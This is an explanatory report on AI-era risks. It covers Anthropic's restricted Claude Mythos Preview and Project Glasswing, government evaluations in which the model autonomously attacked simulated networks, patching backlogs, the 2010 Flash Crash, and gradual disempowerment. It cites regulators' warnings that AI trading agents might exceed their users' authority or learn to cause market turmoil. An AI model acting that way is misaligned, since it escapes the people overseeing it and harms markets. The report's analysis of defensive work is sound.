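Utilities can prepare to run their equipment by hand. In December 2015 hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. The power companies restored it within hours by sending workers to the substations to close the circuit breakers manually. Companies that have automated more of their network, or no longer employ enough people who can operate it without computers, would probably take longer.

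## Cyberattacks: repairing software before flaws are exploited

Attackers break into networks by exploiting flaws in software as well as by using stolen passwords. The lasting remedy for a flaw is patching, which means repairing the program and getting its users to install the repaired version. AI has made flaws much faster to find, but people still do most of the work after that. In April 2026 Anthropic decided against a general release of its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because it judged the model too good at finding flaws and writing exploits, which are programs that take advantage of flaws. It let only selected defenders use the model, under Project Glasswing.

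### Who got access

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing with Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks, and also gave access to more than 40 other organisations. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 2 June, announced about 150 more in over 15 countries. The new group included suppliers of power, water and health care, few of which had taken part at first.

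That brought the total to about 200 organisations, but Anthropic thinks that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need such tools. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan list schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies among the places with weak defences. Some of these benefit indirectly. For example, a school that runs Windows is safer once Microsoft has repaired flaws in it. But this doesn't help if the school's weakest point is an old timetable program whose maker has no access to the model.

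### A simulated attack in 32 steps

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Mythos Preview on "The Last Ones", a simulated company network of about 20 machines. Taking over the whole network requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that in April the model became the first to complete all 32 steps, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

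In May a newer version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts, up from three for the April version, according to AISI. The improvement is probably real, because the newer version also completed a simulated attack on an industrial control system in 3 of 10 attempts, which the April version had never done. With so few attempts, the increase from three to six could easily be luck on its own.

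The simulation is easier than most real attacks. The model starts with access to the network, nobody is defending it, and setting off an alarm has no consequences. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own, but AISI could not say how the model would perform against well-defended ones. Alarms matter a lot because attackers can try repeatedly. If each attempt has a 30% chance of success and the attempts are independent, an attacker who can try five times unnoticed has an 83% chance of getting in at least once, but a defender who notices the first failure may prevent the other four attempts.

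### What the model found

By late May the partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in their software, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6 two versions earlier.

It is less clear how much of this was due to a better model. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most of which test exploit writing, and estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the previous trend. It found no comparable benchmark for discovering flaws. In May, the number of serious flaws published by 21 notable organisations was 262% above the 2025 average. But the project offered partners up to $100 million worth of access to the model, and they might have found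 many of the same flaws by spending that much on older models.

The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had already checked their code with several AI tools. The AI model Mythos Preview then reported five flaws, but only one was a real vulnerability, and it was minor. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model found more than earlier tools had. This result comes from one unusually well-checked program, so it is weak evidence about neglected code, which should have more flaws left to find.

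### From discovery to installation

The model found one serious flaw in wolfSSL, a cryptography library that billions of devices use to check that a website is genuine. An attacker could have used the flaw to forge a certificate and set up a fake bank site that looked legitimate. WolfSSL's maintainers have fixed it, but a router that contains the library stays vulnerable until its manufacturer adds the new version to the router's software and the owner installs the update. If the manufacturer has gone out of business or no longer supports the router, the fix may never arrive.

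Anthropic has also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and use, and which often depend on volunteers. It passes some of the suspected flaws to one of six outside security firms, which tries to reproduce them before the maintainers receive a report. Anthropic reports others straight to the maintainers, sometimes at their request. The maintainers then decide whether the flaw matters, write a fix and release it.

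The counts below come from Anthropic's (2026) dashboard for these projects. Openwall (2026), which runs a mailing list on software security, preserved the May figures.

| Open-source flaws | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to have a fix | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reported flaws with a fix | 6% | 12% |
| Reported, with no known fix | 1,499 | 4,458 |

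Maintainers released about three fixes a day between May and November, while Anthropic's total of reported flaws grew by about 21 a day. Even if the reports stopped, maintainers would need nearly four years to clear the rest at that rate. This estimate probably overstates the backlog, since Anthropic misses some unannounced fixes, and some reports are wrong or too trivial to act on. But a much larger number of suspected flaws still awaited review. By November, the outside firms had reviewed only 6,376 of the 37,966 that the models had flagged.

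The firms judged 94% of those flaws to be real. That figure includes flaws someone had already reported and others the maintainers may not want to fix. The firms had not checked almost two-thirds of the reports that maintainers received, so the maintainers have to find the mistakes in those themselves.

Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared the severity ratings that Claude and the software's maintainers gave to the same flaws. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that severely. Garrity also found that Anthropic's dashboard listed 421 fixes when its detailed ledger showed 202. His employer, VulnCheck, sells information about software flaws, but he worked from Anthropic's published records. Anthropic has since corrected some of its totals. Three totals fell in November, mainly because many reported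 flaws turned out to be duplicates, according to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026).

When severity ratings are exaggerated, a volunteer with 20 supposedly urgent reports can't tell which flaw to fix first. The Linux Foundation's *Introducing Project Glasswing* describes maintainers under more stress than ever, partly from AI-generated reports. Some maintainers have asked Anthropic to slow down.

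Companies repair their own code much faster than open-source maintainers do. Customers of Claude Security, a scanning tool built on a publicly available model, patched more than 2,100 flaws in its first three weeks, more than three times as many as open-source maintainers are known to have patched by November. A company can assign paid staff to the work and doesn't need to persuade a stranger that the flaw is real.

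### The adaptation window in days

The time defenders have depends on when others can get a comparable model. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that two leading open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by four to seven months on cyber tasks, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as models released four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4-Pro about as well as one released five months earlier.

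The seven-month figure comes from the simulated network, where GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was also seven months older and was not the best model of its time, so DeepSeek's lag on this test was longer than the headline range suggests. An attacker may accept a weaker model if it is cheap. At list prices, one long attempt at the network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

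Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. If open models lag by four to seven months, as AISI estimated, they would match it between early August and early November. AISI warned that it was not predicting whether open models would match April's unusually large jump. The next strong open-weight model, Kimi K3, did not match it. British and American government testers found Kimi K3 well behind the leading American models at writing exploits, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within six to 12 months, between December 2026 and June 2027.

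The window was shorter for some skills. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which also appeared in April, completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. Mythos Preview had the same result in April, though Epoch AI rates the version given to Glasswing partners as much better than GPT-5.5 at writing exploits. GPT-5.5 was also a closed model, so OpenAI could still monitor its use.

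Maintainers have to patch flaws within this window. Anthropic said in May that a serious flaw found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to fix on average. Maintainers had fixed 75 of the 530 serious flaws reported by then, and the average presumably leaves out the unfixed ones, so the true figure is probably much longer. By convention, researchers publish a flaw 90 days after discovery if no fix has appeared.

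Installing fixes adds more time. Verizon's 2024 report on data breaches found that, once a fix was available, organisations took about 55 days to deal with half of the flaws on their systems that attackers were known to exploit. They probably take longer to deal with other flaws. The example below combines these figures with invented times for checking and reporting a flaw.

| Step | Fast case | Slow case |
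|---|---|---|
| Check and report the flaw (invented) | 7 days | 60 days |
| Write and release a fix | 14 days | 90 days |
| Install it on half of the affected systems | 55 days | 55 days |
| Total | 76 days | 205 days |

Four months is about 122 days and seven months about 213. In the fast case, half of the systems are safe well before the shorter window closes. In the slow case, half are safe 83 days after the shorter window closes and about a week before the longer one does. In both cases, the other half are still exposed at that point.

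Releasing a fix can also reveal a flaw that attackers didn't know about. They can compare the old and new versions of a program to find out what the maintainers repaired, then attack anyone who hasn't installed the new version. Verizon found that mass exploitation of such flaws typically became visible within five days. Models that write exploits well could shorten that time further. A large number of fixes can therefore temporarily increase the danger to operators who are slow to install them.

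The WannaCry ransomware attack of 2017, which did not involve AI, used a serious Windows flaw that Microsoft had already fixed. Microsoft released the fix on 14 March, and WannaCry spread around the world on 12 May, 59 days later. It disrupted about a third of the hospital trusts in England and forced the health service to cancel an estimated 19,000 appointments. Most of the infected computers in the health service ran a version of Windows for which the fix had been available since March.

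Hospitals had some reason to be slow to install updates. An update can break a program that doctors depend on, so technicians need to test it first. A factory or power station may be able to stop its machines for maintenance only once a year. Other equipment stays in use after its manufacturer stops supporting it, and its owner can only replace it or isolate it from the rest of the network. More reports of software flaws from a better model don't help these owners unless they also get the money and staff to act on them.

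### Help for maintainers and operators

Volunteers maintain much of the software that large companies use for free. OpenSSL, which protected much of the world's web traffic, was receiving about $2,000 a year in donations when researchers found a severe flaw in it in 2014. The German government's Sovereign Tech Agency now pays for work on important open-source software. When Anthropic launched Glasswing, it gave $4 million to open-source security organisations and offered $100 million in usage credits for the model. Giving maintainers a larger share would probably have made people safer, because the shortage is now in the capacity to repair flaws.

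Rescorla recommends that governments concentrate on critical systems, such as hospitals, transport, power and water, and on widely used open-source software with no large company behind it. Governments could identify the most important systems, coordinate the work and fund it. That would reach some of the organisations that a scheme for large software makers leaves out.

AI can write some of the repairs. The American defence research agency DARPA tested this in its AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025. Seven teams' automated systems searched real open-source programs for flaws that the organisers had planted. The systems found 54 of these flaws and repaired 43, at an average cost of about $152 per task. They also found 18 flaws that were already in the programs, and produced fixes for 11. These results predate Mythos Preview, so newer systems can probably do better. But a maintainer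 who receives an automated fix for a real flaw has no known answer to compare it with, and has to check that the fix works and breaks nothing else.

Programmers could also prevent many flaws by switching programming languages. Programs in C and C++ can write data outside the memory reserved for it, or use memory they have already released. Most of the flaws whose details Anthropic has published are errors of this kind. Memory-safe languages such as Rust prevent nearly all of them. Rewriting an old program used to cost too much, but Rescorla points to Bun, a tool for running JavaScript, whose developers rewrote it in Rust in less than two weeks with the help of an Anthropic model. He doubts that anyone can properly review so much new code, and considers it an open question whether such rewrites make software safer.

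A less drastic approach is to leave the old code alone and use a safe language only for new code. This helped Google cut memory errors from 76% of Android's security flaws in 2019 to 24% in 2024. Neither approach would necessarily have prevented the wolfSSL flaw, which was a mistake in how the library checked certificates.

Operators need to know which fixes are urgent. The CVE programme, which the American government funds, gives each publicly known flaw a number so that everyone refers to it the same way. CISA also keeps a list of flaws that attackers are already exploiting, which technicians can use to decide what to install first. These services are fragile. In 2024 the government's main vulnerability database fell badly behind in analysing new entries, and in April 2025 the contract for running the CVE programme came within a day of expiring. The EU opened its own database the following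 month.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has also required makers of software and connected devices to report any flaw in their products that they know attackers are exploiting. They must send a first warning within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours and a final report within 14 days of having a fix. The reports go to a national response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA. Similar deadlines apply to severe security incidents, except that manufacturers have a month for the final report.

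Reports made under these duties could warn other users early in an attack, but the duties don't apply to a flaw that only a researcher or a defender's AI model has found. Few of the thousands of flaws on Anthropic's dashboard would therefore need reporting under the Act.

The rest of the Act, which applies from 11 December 2027, is more relevant to the backlog. Manufacturers will have to repair flaws and provide security updates, normally for at least five years. A manufacturer that finds a flaw in an open-source component will have to tell the component's maintainers and share any fix it has written. This should move some of the work from volunteers to the companies that profit from their code.

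The Act's duty to provide updates doesn't cover products sold before December 2027 unless someone substantially modifies them later, though its reporting duty does cover these older products. The Act also excludes medical devices, which come under separate EU rules. A hospital with a ten-year-old scanner will still have to protect it by other means.

### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

Kapoor and Narayanan expect defenders to adapt to the new models, as they did to earlier tools. Automated programs for finding flaws have outperformed people for years, and anyone can download them. Defenders gained more from these programs than attackers did, partly because defenders have better access to their own systems. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that past transitions were painful, and that teenagers once brought down major websites with new kinds of attack.

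Rescorla thinks attackers have the advantage now and may keep it for some time. Both sides have similar tools, but attackers can use a flaw as soon as they find it, while defenders must write a fix and get it installed. He considers Mozilla's success a poor guide to the future because Mozilla had the model before attackers did. A Mozilla engineer has argued that a program contains a finite number of flaws, so defenders will eventually find them all. Rescorla accepts that this may happen in the long run. However, new features can bring new flaws, so defenders would also have to scan new code before release.

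How much protection defenders gain by fixing flaws depends on whether attackers find the same ones. Suppose a program has 1,000 flaws, attackers know ten of them, and defenders find and fix 200. If both sides search at random, the defenders will fix only about two of the ten flaws the attackers know. If both sides use similar AI models that tend to find the same flaws, the defenders may fix nearly all ten.

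Before modern AI, attackers and defenders seem to have rarely found the same flaws. A 2017 study by the research organisation RAND estimated that outsiders discovered and published about 5.7% of a collection of secret flaws in a year. The overlap may be larger now. Maintainers already receive duplicate reports from researchers using AI tools, and Garrity found 18 flaws that maintainers had fixed before Anthropic reported them. More overlap makes each fix more valuable and delay more dangerous, because an attacker's model is more likely to be able to find a flaw that a defender's model has found.

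The balance therefore probably differs between targets. A browser company that can scan its code before release and update its users' computers automatically may end up safer than before. A hospital that has to wait for three suppliers and test each update may be worse off for years, even with the same information.

### Who should choose the defenders

Anthropic's main argument for restricting Mythos Preview was that no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse. Limited access would let defenders repair important software first. The independent software developer Willison (2026) wrote in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing* that the restriction sounded necessary.

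Kapoor and Narayanan accept that restricting access might help in the short run, but note that open models are only months behind. They also worry that governments trying to stop the spread of these capabilities would need ever more control over what companies and researchers may publish. The worry about government control applies less to Glasswing, because a company chose to limit its own product.

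Glasswing does concentrate power in another way, because Anthropic decided which companies could use a tool that finds weaknesses in almost anyone's software. The first partners included some of the world's richest technology companies and two large sellers of security products, whose smaller competitors had to wait. A company in a country with no partners had no obvious way to appeal the decision.

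The public still benefits when Apple or Microsoft repairs software that hundreds of millions of people use, and a general release in April would have given attackers the same tool on the same day. That seems a good reason to start with the largest software makers if the delay for others is some months, but it is a much weaker reason to let a developer keep deciding for years who gets access. Published criteria, a quota for hospitals and utilities, and an independent body to hear complaints would reduce the problem without opening the model to everyone.

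A government could make the selection instead, but that would concentrate power too. According to a notice on Anthropic's website, after the launch of Glasswing the US government used export-control rules to order all access to two later Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, suspended. A hospital or water company that relies on such a model for its defence therefore needs a way to keep working if it suddenly loses access.

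## Automated trading: the Flash Crash of 2010

Gradual loss of control, unlike weapons and cyberattacks, normally involves no attacker. Chin cites the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010 as a precedent. American share prices plunged and largely recovered in about half an hour as automated trading programs reacted to one another. Those programs were far simpler than today's AI models.

### The fall and the recovery

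Two US agencies investigated the crash together: the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees share trading, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reproduces most of their report's summary.

Investors were already nervous about European government debt that day. Many of them traded the E-mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. By 2:30 p.m., standing orders to buy E-minis had fallen to $2.65 billion, less than half the morning's level.

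At 2:32 a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. Officials identified the company as Waddell & Reed, according to a New York Times article quoted in *Flash Crash report released* (2010). Barclays Capital had supplied the selling program, but Waddell & Reed set it to sell 9% of the number of contracts traded across the whole market in the previous minute, whatever the price.

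This setting made the speed of the sale depend on how much everyone else traded. If the market traded 20,000 contracts in one minute, the program would aim to sell 1,800 a minute. If volume rose to 100,000, the target would rise to 9,000, even if a few firms were just trading the same contracts back and forth. The sale took 20 minutes, while an earlier sale of as many contracts, which the company had made partly by hand and with programs that also took account of price and time, had taken more than five hours.

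High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell very fast and rarely hold much for long, probably bought many of the first contracts. Between 2:41 and 2:44 they sold about 2,000 contracts. Trading volume rose, so the fund's program sold faster. Shortly after 2:45, high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts in 14 seconds, but their holdings grew by only about 200. The price fell another 1.7% in roughly that time.

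At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed, and by 3:08 the E-mini was nearly back to its level before the plunge.

The fall had meanwhile spread to shares, because traders who bought cheap E-minis sold the matching shares. Many firms that normally stand ready to buy had programmed their systems to pause after a sharp price move, and some then withdrew from the market. A few sell orders met only placeholder bids of a penny, which market makers had posted because they were required to quote a price. (The SEC banned such quotes later that year.) The Dow Jones index fell by nearly 1,000 points, which briefly erased $1 trillion in market value, according to CNN Money (2010).

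That evening the exchanges and FINRA, the brokers' self-regulator, cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40 p.m. An investor who had sold at 55% below the earlier price still bore the loss. Trading firms complained that the process was not transparent. Not knowing which trades would be cancelled also put firms at risk during the crash itself, because a firm that bought a collapsing share and sold something else as a hedge could have only one of the two trades cancelled.

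### The dispute over the cause

Waddell & Reed said that its sale made up only about 1% of the day's E-mini trading and that the price had risen during the sale, according to FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in ‘flash crash’ probe*. The 1% figure is misleading because most of the day's volume came from people who bought and sold in roughly equal amounts. During the 13-minute fall, investors reducing their positions sold a little over 80,000 contracts net, including about 35,000 sold by Waddell & Reed. The point about the price is stronger, because the program sold the other 40,000 or so contracts after the pause, mostly while prices were rising. The sale could therefore have caused a crash only in combination with a shortage of buyers.

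*The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2014) uses confidential trading records to examine the role of high-frequency traders. The 16 accounts in this group rarely held more than 4,000 contracts combined, on that day or the three days before, so they would not have absorbed a sale of 75,000. The paper concludes that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but made it worse, by taking the last contracts available at a price before slower traders could get them. This doesn't independently confirm the regulators' account, which drew on an early version of the same research, and other researchers can't check the confidential data.

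In 2015 the CFTC, a US regulator, also blamed Navinder Sarao, a trader in London. It accused him of spoofing, which means placing orders with the intention of cancelling them, to mislead others. It said his program had put close to $200 million of downward pressure on the E-mini for more than two hours before the plunge. Sarao admitted in 2016 that he had contributed to the imbalance between buy and sell orders, and a court ordered him to pay over $38 million, according to the CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016). The Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020) reported that he received a year of home detention and avoided prison because he helped the government catch other cheats.

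Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in a separate paper also titled *The Flash Crash*, largely support the regulators' original account. They consider it "highly unlikely" that Sarao's orders could have caused the crash, according to FindKnowDo's *Academics Deconstruct the Flash Crash of 2010*. His guilty plea doesn't contradict them, since he could have contributed to an imbalance without causing the crash. He also admitted using his program from 2009 to 2014, and the market didn't collapse on the other days.

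A rival explanation is that the links between markets failed. Arbitrageurs, traders who buy where something is cheap and sell where it costs more, normally connect a large seller in one market with buyers in others. Menkveld and Yueshen's *The Flash Crash* (2019) offers evidence, which the researchers call "suggestive", that this activity broke down and left the seller with only local buyers. Prices in different markets had moved out of line just before the crash, and the shares affected first were also the first to crash, according to INSEAD Knowledge. Arbitrage may have failed partly because prices were already moving too fast.

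In all of these accounts, the crash required the actions of several parties. Even Sarao, who meant to mislead other traders, seems to have wanted a profit rather than a crash. CFTC commissioner Bart Chilton's view at the time that "there was no one culprit" (*Crash Cart*, 2010) has held up well.

### Bands, halts and broker checks

In June 2010, regulators and exchanges first tried pausing trading in a large company's shares for five minutes if the price moved 10% within five minutes. But the pause began only after the extreme trades had happened. On 31 May 2012 the SEC approved price bands that prevent such trades, and revised the rules for halting the whole market, as the SEC's *Investor Bulletin* explains. The third main rule, on checks by brokers, dates from November 2010.

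| Rule | Threshold | Effect | Who applies it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price bands for single shares | 5% above or below the average price of the last five minutes for large companies, 10% for most others, and wider for shares at $3 or less | No trades outside the band; a five-minute pause if prices stay stuck at its edge for 15 seconds | Exchanges |
| Market-wide halts | S&P 500 falls 7%, 13% or 20% below the previous day's close | 15 minutes at 7% or 13% (only before 3:25 p.m.); rest of the day at 20% | Exchanges |
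| Pre-trade risk checks | Limits that each broker sets for credit, price and order size | The broker's system rejects the order | Brokers |

For example, if a large company's shares have averaged $100, nobody can sell them for less than $95. This limit moves with the average, so it slows a lasting fall but doesn't prevent it.

The crash never triggered the old market-wide halts, which started at a 10% fall in the Dow. It would probably have triggered a halt under the new threshold, since preliminary figures from the SEC (2010) put the S&P 500's low at 8.58% below the previous close. All trading would then have stopped for 15 minutes, although a five-second pause turned out to be enough for the E-mini. A joint advisory committee thought the short pause had worked well but might be inadequate after major news, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*.

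Checks by brokers address mistakes that a single firm can catch. Some brokers used to let clients send orders straight to an exchange under the broker's name without checking them. The SEC's Market Access Rule ended this for shares, but it lets brokers set the exact limits, and they can set them wrong. In August 2012 faulty software at the broker Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders and lost the firm more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. Even good checks might have let Waddell & Reed's sale through, because the company could afford it and meant to make it, and the program sold in small pieces. The SEC's rule also doesn't cover futures.

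### August 2015

The price bands had their first severe test on 24 August 2015, when worries about China's economy led to heavy selling. Before the market opened, the E-mini had fallen 5%, the most its rules then allowed, according to the SEC's *Equity Market Volatility on August 24, 2015* (2015). Exchanges halted trading in individual securities 1,278 times that day, according to The Trade's *Market opening failures increased summer volatility*. An estimate in Markets Media's *August volatility draws SEC scrutiny on ETFs* is that about 85% of the halts affected exchange-traded funds, which are baskets of shares that trade like a single share.

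Some of the halts made matters worse. Traders work out what a fund is worth from the prices of the shares it holds, and they can't do this reliably while some of those shares aren't trading. They therefore offered less for the funds or avoided them, which led to more price swings and more halts. Exchanges also differed in when and how they responded, which added to the confusion, according to Compliance Week's *Exchanges join forces to harmonize trading halts* (2016).

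Exchanges sometimes centred the bands on the wrong price. If a security did not trade in the opening auction, the exchange centred its first band on the midpoint between the highest bid and the lowest asking price. Suppose a fund is worth $98, but the highest bid is $60 and the lowest asking price is $100. The midpoint is $80, so a 10% band permits trades only between $72 and $88 and blocks trades at $98. According to the SEC, most halts were in securities that had not traded at the opening. Since July 2016, exchanges have used the previous day's closing price in such cases.

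The rules were only part of the problem. In *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, Gerig and Murphy trace the funds' halts to a surge in trading and a retreat by the firms that normally stand ready to trade. Better price bands would have prevented some halts but could not have brought those firms back.

### March 2020 and the rush to sell

The market-wide halts went unused until the Covid-19 pandemic. The S&P 500 then fell 7% on 9, 12, 16 and 18 March 2020, and each time all share trading stopped for 15 minutes. None of these falls reached the 13% threshold. A working group of exchanges and other firms concluded in 2021 that the halts had worked as intended and calmed the market.

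That is hard to verify, partly because nobody knows what would have happened without the halts. On three of the four days the index closed below the level that had triggered the halt, but this doesn't prove that the halts failed. In March 2020 investors had good reason to think that companies were worth less, and although a halt can give people time to think, it couldn't change that reason. In 2010, by contrast, prices recovered because nothing had happened to most companies.

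Critics argue that halts can also speed up a fall through what is known as the magnet effect. An investor who expects trading to stop soon may sell early to avoid being stuck, which brings the halt closer. In 2024, Hui Chen, Anton Petukhov, Jiang Wang and Hao Xing published a theoretical model in the Journal of Finance in which a halt rule makes prices more volatile near the threshold and more likely to reach it.

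China's experience fits the argument. In January 2016 it introduced a rule that halted trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. The thresholds were close together, so investors who returned after the first halt had little time to sell before the second. The market hit both on 4 January and again on 7 January, when it was open for less than half an hour. The authorities suspended the rule after four trading days. American investors have less reason to rush after a first halt, because the second threshold is six percentage points beyond the first and only a 20% fall closes the market for the day.

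### AI agents as traders

Financial authorities now worry about programs that learn and act more independently than those of 2010. In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that firms relying on similar AI models might all sell at once. It also said that a model could learn that turmoil is profitable and act to cause it, without anybody intending this.

In December 2025 FINRA warned American brokers that AI agents might act without human approval or exceed the authority their users meant to give them, and that firms might struggle to reconstruct the agents' decisions. Authorities may not have the information to tell how likely these problems are. The Financial Stability Board, which brings together regulators from large economies, reported in October 2025 that many authorities were still at an early stage of monitoring AI in finance. In January 2026 the UK House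 of Commons Treasury Committee criticised British authorities for waiting to see what happened and called for stress tests based on AI-related market shocks.

Price bands block an extreme trade whatever kind of program places the order, but a pause is less certain to help. It gives a firm five or 15 minutes to decide whether to switch off its agent, which may not be enough if nobody there understands what the agent was doing. An agent that learns from past halts might also sell just before the next one.

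### How good the analogy is

In the Flash Crash, the harm came from how the trading programs interacted, although most of them did roughly what their owners had set them to do. Barclays could have built a price limit into its selling program, which might have helped that day, but it had no control over the high-frequency traders or the firms that withdrew. A developer whose model is one of many in an economy would likewise have no control over the others.

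Chin points out that although the market collapsed in minutes, the move to automated high-frequency trading took years. The E-mini had traded only electronically since 1997, and by May 2010 the 16 high-frequency accounts made up about a third of its trading volume. Some firms switched back to manual trading during the crash, but because volume had risen almost tenfold, they no longer had enough staff to follow all the shares.

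The comparison is much weaker when it comes to stopping the harm. Everyone could see within minutes that a large company's shares should not cost a penny, whereas no published price would show a fall in people's influence over an economy. Most prices recovered the same afternoon, and the exchanges could cancel the worst trades, but lost skills, jobs and institutions would take far longer to restore.

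Exchanges could also stop trading for everyone at once, and regulators could revise rules that worked badly, as they did after August 2015. No comparable body can pause the use of AI across an economy. Even if one existed, a 15-minute halt would do nothing to stop a change that takes decades, and a long halt would disrupt every business that depended on AI.

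## Gradual loss of control: the argument and the proposed remedies

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could permanently lose their influence over the economy, the state and culture even if no AI system tried to seize power. The argument is roughly that companies and governments serve people partly because they need people's labour, spending and consent, and AI can increasingly take the place of all three. On this view, rights such as voting depend in the long run on that need, so they may lose their force when it disappears. Losing influence over the economy also makes it harder to keep influence over politics and culture, and vice versa. No single company or country gains by refusing to replace people with AI, because its competitors would overtake it.

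### Whether institutions serve people now

Kulveit and colleagues claim only that today's institutions serve people to some extent. A factory owner has to pay workers enough to keep them, and a government that mistreats its citizens risks strikes, tax evasion and mutiny.

Some critics doubt even this modest starting point. In *Gradual Empowerment?* (Marginal Revolution, 2025), the economist Tyler Cowen asks, "When were humans ever in control to begin with?" According to *preconditions of gradual disempowerment*, the argument assumes that institutions still respond to people well enough to correct their mistakes, and anyone who doubts this has to re-examine the rest of the argument.

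Some evidence supports this doubt. *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), by the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page, compared policy decisions on 1,779 questions with what Americans had told pollsters. It found that average citizens' preferences had almost no effect once it accounted for what wealthy people and interest groups wanted. Critics replied that average and wealthy Americans agree on most questions, so ordinary people often get what they want anyway.

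This doesn't defeat the argument, because people with little influence can still lose what they have. Even under a dictator, farmers and soldiers have some influence because he needs them. But it makes remedies look harder, since a legislature that already ignores most voters is unlikely to protect them from AI.

### Whether AI could take people's place

In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), the economist Pascual Restrepo models an economy in which computers can do all economically valuable work. As computing power grows, wages settle at the cost of the computing needed to do the same job, and workers' share of national income shrinks towards zero. People may still work, for instance as nurses or priests if others prefer a human, but growth no longer depends on them. Wages in the model don't have to fall below today's, but workers lose bargaining power because the economy would carry on almost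 unchanged if they all stayed at home.

The model's most important premise, that AI and robots can do everything, is an assumption. According to *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), accounts of gradual disempowerment generally assume that AI will keep progressing without interruption. If progress stalls while most jobs still need a person for some part of the work, that person becomes the bottleneck and may even earn more.

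Companies also need customers, but this may not protect people who lose their jobs, because a company can sell to other companies, governments and the rich. For example, a mine that supplies a chip factory that supplies a data centre has no direct need for ordinary shoppers.

### Income without influence

Most of the disagreement is about what happens after wages collapse. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson argues that people would still own the capital. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the human owners of capital. If they do earn wages, governments can tax those wages. Davidson therefore expects wealth to become very concentrated but to stay in human hands.

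Cowen also expects wide ownership, because people are already copying the Chinese model DeepSeek for very little money. That seems too optimistic, because when anyone can copy a model, the profits tend to go to whoever owns what remains scarce, such as chips, electricity and land. Most people own little of this. The richest 10% of Americans hold close to 90% of the shares that American households own, and index funds may miss much of the growth if it happens in private companies.

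Both sides can be partly right about, for example, how the less wealthy 90% of a population would fare in a hypothetical automation boom that triples the economy.

| Invented example | Today | After automation, no new tax | After automation, 25% tax on capital income, shared equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole economy | 100 | 300 | 300 |
| Wages of the less wealthy 90% | 40 | 10 | 10 |
| Their income from capital, after the new tax | 4 | 28.5 | 21.4 |
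| Their payments from the state | 0 | 0 | 64.1 |
| Their total income | 44 | 38.5 | 95.5 |

Without the tax, these people end up poorer in a country three times as rich. With it, their income more than doubles, but two-thirds of it comes from payments the government could cut, and they can no longer threaten to strike if it does. Davidson's objection is therefore a good answer to the fear that everyone will be poor, but a weaker one to the fear that most people will be powerless.

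Welfare states offer some reassurance because they support pensioners, children and disabled people, many of whom do no paid work. Pensioners are a special case, since they paid in while they worked and today's workers expect to grow old themselves. But governments also support people who have never been able to work, apparently because voters think it right. This suggests that people's rights don't depend only on whether the economy needs their work. It is harder to know whether such support would last if the great majority received it and a small, powerful minority paid for it.

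Oil states come closer to this situation, because their governments can fund themselves from oil revenue and need less from their citizens. *Position* (2026), a paper proposing a tax on AI use, cites Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman and claims that most of their citizens live in abject poverty. This is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, where most citizens are fairly well off. But they have little say in how their rulers govern, so the two countries are better examples of citizens who have income without political influence.

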